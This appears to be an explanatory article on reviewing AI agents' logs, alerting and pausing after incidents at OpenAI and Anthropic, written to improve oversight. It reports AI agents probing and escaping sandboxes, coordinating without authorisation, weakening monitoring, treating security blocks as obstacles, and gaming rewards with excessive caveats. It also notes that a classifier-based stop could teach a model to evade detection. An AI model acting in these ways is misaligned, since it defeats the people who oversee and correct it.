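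This helps explain why Anthropic's earlier practice was unlikely to be enough. The company says it monitored some high-risk evaluations, including in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It doesn't give the sample size. A 10% sample of the 141,006 runs would have had a 47% chance of including at least one of the six, and a 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance. The automated review would also have had to detect the problem in any of the six that were sampled.

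#### When to search instead

A targeted search changes the odds by selecting a small group of runs in which the fault is more common. The improvement is

share of bad runs selected ÷ share of all runs selected

If a search selects 1% of runs and that selection includes 90% of the bad ones, the fault is 90 times more common among the runs people read. The break-in rate among them would rise from one in 23,501 to one in 261. A reader would then need to read about 780 selected runs for the same 95% chance of seeing a case, which would take 130 hours at ten minutes each. The computer would have to search about 78,000 runs to find that many.

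Searching logs to decide which runs to read saves time only if reviewers search for the right thing. A search that selects 1% of all runs and only 1% of the bad ones is no better than choosing runs at random. If it selects none of the bad ones, reviewers will miss them all, even if they read every run it selects.

The Keller deletion was one wrong merge among 1,200. If the clerk reads merges at random, the chance of finding it equals the share of merges read, so a 95% chance would require reading 1,140. A database query for merged records with different birth dates would find it in seconds, but somebody would first have to realise that relatives can share a name and an address.

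Reviewing randomly chosen runs can reveal faults that nobody thought of in advance, and it gives an unbiased estimate of how common faults are. If a careful reader finds nothing wrong in 3,000 random runs, faults probably occur in fewer than one in 1,000 runs. A search for one kind of problem can't support that conclusion about other kinds.

Reviewers probably use their time best by reading a small random sample of logs, plus any that the searches flag. When they find a new fault in the sample, the company can write a search for it and run it on every log it has kept. Huo and colleagues similarly recommend automatic alerts for unusual sequences of tool calls and repeated failed steps, along with regular samples for people who know the business to read.

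They also suggest linking users' complaints to the relevant transcripts and ranking the complaints by frequency and effect on the business. Each complaint can give the company another fault to search for, but this isn't unprompted detection, because a user has to complain first.

### Who reads and who can stop the agent

A sample of logs will probably go unread in a busy week if nobody is assigned to review it. IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, warns that companies preparing for Article 26 often point to an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. It recommends evidence that names a reviewer and shows which decisions that person may make, what triggers an intervention, how to escalate a problem, and what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

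Article 26 requires overseers to have authority as well as training, because a well-trained log reader who has to find a director before stopping an agent may lose hours. At the shop, the clerk should be able to suspend the agent without approval and explain afterwards. Stopping it for a morning delays some merges, but letting it continue might cause other customers to lose their warranties. The choice would be harder for an agent that controlled something people relied on every minute, so each agent should have its own criteria for stopping.

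OpenAI's plans after the Hugging Face attack focus on this stage of the response. OpenAI has connected its chain-of-thought monitors to a system that aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page someone at any hour. If on-call staff can't conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

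On 27 June the on-call staff let the evaluation continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would need proof that nothing was wrong before letting it continue, and they could hardly have called the alert false after tracing the port sweep to the company's own agents. OpenAI describes the rule as covering alerts from chain-of-thought monitors, but it plans a wider framework that would also cover security signals.

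If both targets are met, a serious concern should lead to a pause about an hour after the monitor flags it. On 19 July, responders took about five and a half hours to begin stopping runs. An hour would still be too slow to stop a deletion like the one at PocketOS, which took seconds, and it doesn't include the time the monitor needs to detect a problem.

OpenAI's own wording leaves the decision to pause with people, although CyberScoop's report on OpenAI's findings described the pause as automatic. OpenAI is also working on a way to terminate evaluations if nobody answers a page promptly, which would be closer to an automatic stop. Another planned tool would let responders find and halt every evaluation of a given type across the company without searching for runs one at a time.

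OpenAI's framework for reporting misalignment internally is less complete. The company says it is developing severity levels with a set response for each. The behaviours that would require escalation include attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or runs, and circumvention of another company's security controls. The message board that staff noticed in May would have counted as unauthorised coordination. OpenAI also plans to specify which teams must take part and who decides on pauses, notices to affected companies and restarts. The decision on restarts matters because the agents were on the internet again within a day or so of the restart on 7 July. SiliconANGLE has reported that OpenAI intends to set separate rules for disclosure outside the company.

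A strict rule can also encourage people to look for reasons to call an alert false, since a pause interrupts colleagues' work. Anthropic has reported that its automated monitors flagged flawed training environments (the tasks and scoring rules a model learns from), but human reviewers dismissed some of these flags as false positives, and those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. OpenAI could check for the same problem by having a second person review a sample of dismissed alerts.

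### Turning findings into new limits

Anthropic's changes put more emphasis on stopping a run without waiting for a person. Its 31 August post describes a classifier that checks whether a model is aggressively probing or trying to escape a test environment, or unexpectedly getting onto the internet. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and then alerts a person. A false alarm interrupts one evaluation run, which is usually easy to repeat. Ending a customer's job could do real damage, so this design may not suit ordinary use.

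If the classifier ended a run during training only when it detected an escape attempt, the model could learn to make attempts that the classifier doesn't detect, because training reinforces whatever raises the model's reward. Anthropic says it modified the classifier for training to avoid creating this incentive, but doesn't explain how. Any company that trains an agent on the results of its own monitoring faces the same risk.

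The company also asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of practices. Several correspond closely to something that went wrong:

- Testers verify before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed, where Anthropic and Irregular had each misunderstood whether the models were offline.
- They confirm that each exercise is solvable, because models with an impossible task tend to look for a way round it.
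- They give the model orders about scope ("You should not access the internet") instead of descriptions ("You do not have internet access").
- They run a live monitor that knows the scope, alerts a person and ends the exercise if the model goes outside it.

Instructing a model not to go online, instead of telling it that it has no internet access, is easy and probably valuable. A model that has been told it has no access and then finds itself online may conclude that the internet it sees is simulated. The instruction would still apply, whatever the model believes about its surroundings.

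Testers should also have the model try to break out of the sandbox first, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sandbox. Unlike a dummy deletion, this can find holes nobody had considered.

A more encouraging example predates the incidents. In February 2026, while training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed the model addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even in tasks that didn't mention one. The habit had apparently spread from tasks that did. The model was also gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive caveats. Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to an earlier version of the model and changed the environments so that it wouldn't learn the habits again. Someone who read the record recognised the problem and had the authority to discard the work, and Anthropic doesn't mention anyone outside the company prompting the review.

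By spring the same system was overloaded. Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them, and a person had to judge each one that the monitors flagged. In April it froze changes for about a month and rebuilt the review process. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repairs. Few businesses could stop their agents' work for a month, but many will have the same bottleneck if they add agents without adding enough people to review the logs.

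Anthropic has some experimental evidence that such repairs can change what agents do later. It deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating had occurred or was possible. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, and it repeatedly tried to get around monitoring. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less. The experiment can't show how much the April freeze achieved, because another language model simulated all the tool results and training on 80 flawed environments is an extreme case.

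A business that only uses agents can do the equivalent by turning each finding into a rule or a test. Huo and colleagues point out that developers often inspect transcripts while debugging but rarely turn those checks into automated tests they can rerun. The shop could require approval for any merge where the birth dates differ, then test the rule on made-up records for a mother and daughter. The company that supplies the agent might also want to hear about the case.

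In their checklist, they advise trying to recover from an agent's failure before escalating it, for example by asking the agent to reflect on its mistake and try again. This is reasonable for a failed calculation, but it needs an exception for an agent that has hit a security limit, because some agents, like Mythos 5 in Anthropic's replays, treat a block as just another obstacle. A review therefore needs to separate ordinary errors, which an agent may retry, from attempts to exceed its permissions, which should go straight to a person.

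### Evidence that the plans work

OpenAI's published plan is evidence of what the company intends, but much of it is not yet in place. In its August report, OpenAI says it "is developing" the severity framework and the tools for halting evaluations. The 30-minute notification is a goal, and the report gives no figures for how quickly staff have responded since.

Anthropic's post reports an early result from running automated monitors over recent internal evaluations. The company found no case in which a model had broken out of its sandbox software to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find faulty settings that models had used, though none led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox. This is somewhat reassuring about those evaluations, but most of them presumably predate the new measures, and the monitors may have missed some cases.

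Later evidence on OpenAI is mixed. In August the company set a goal of monitoring the model's reasoning in every workload where the model has access to tools. METR's October estimate of the monitoring system's coverage suggests that OpenAI was still short of that goal. OpenAI also disclosed that month that agents had weakened parts of its monitoring, which is a bad sign, although the company did at least find out.

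The most useful figures would be the number of severe alerts, how long it took to pause the run after each one, how many alerts staff wrongly dismissed, and how many incidents the company found before an outsider did. A company could measure its response time before any attack by setting off a harmless port sweep at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, without warning the on-call staff, and timing how long the run continues.
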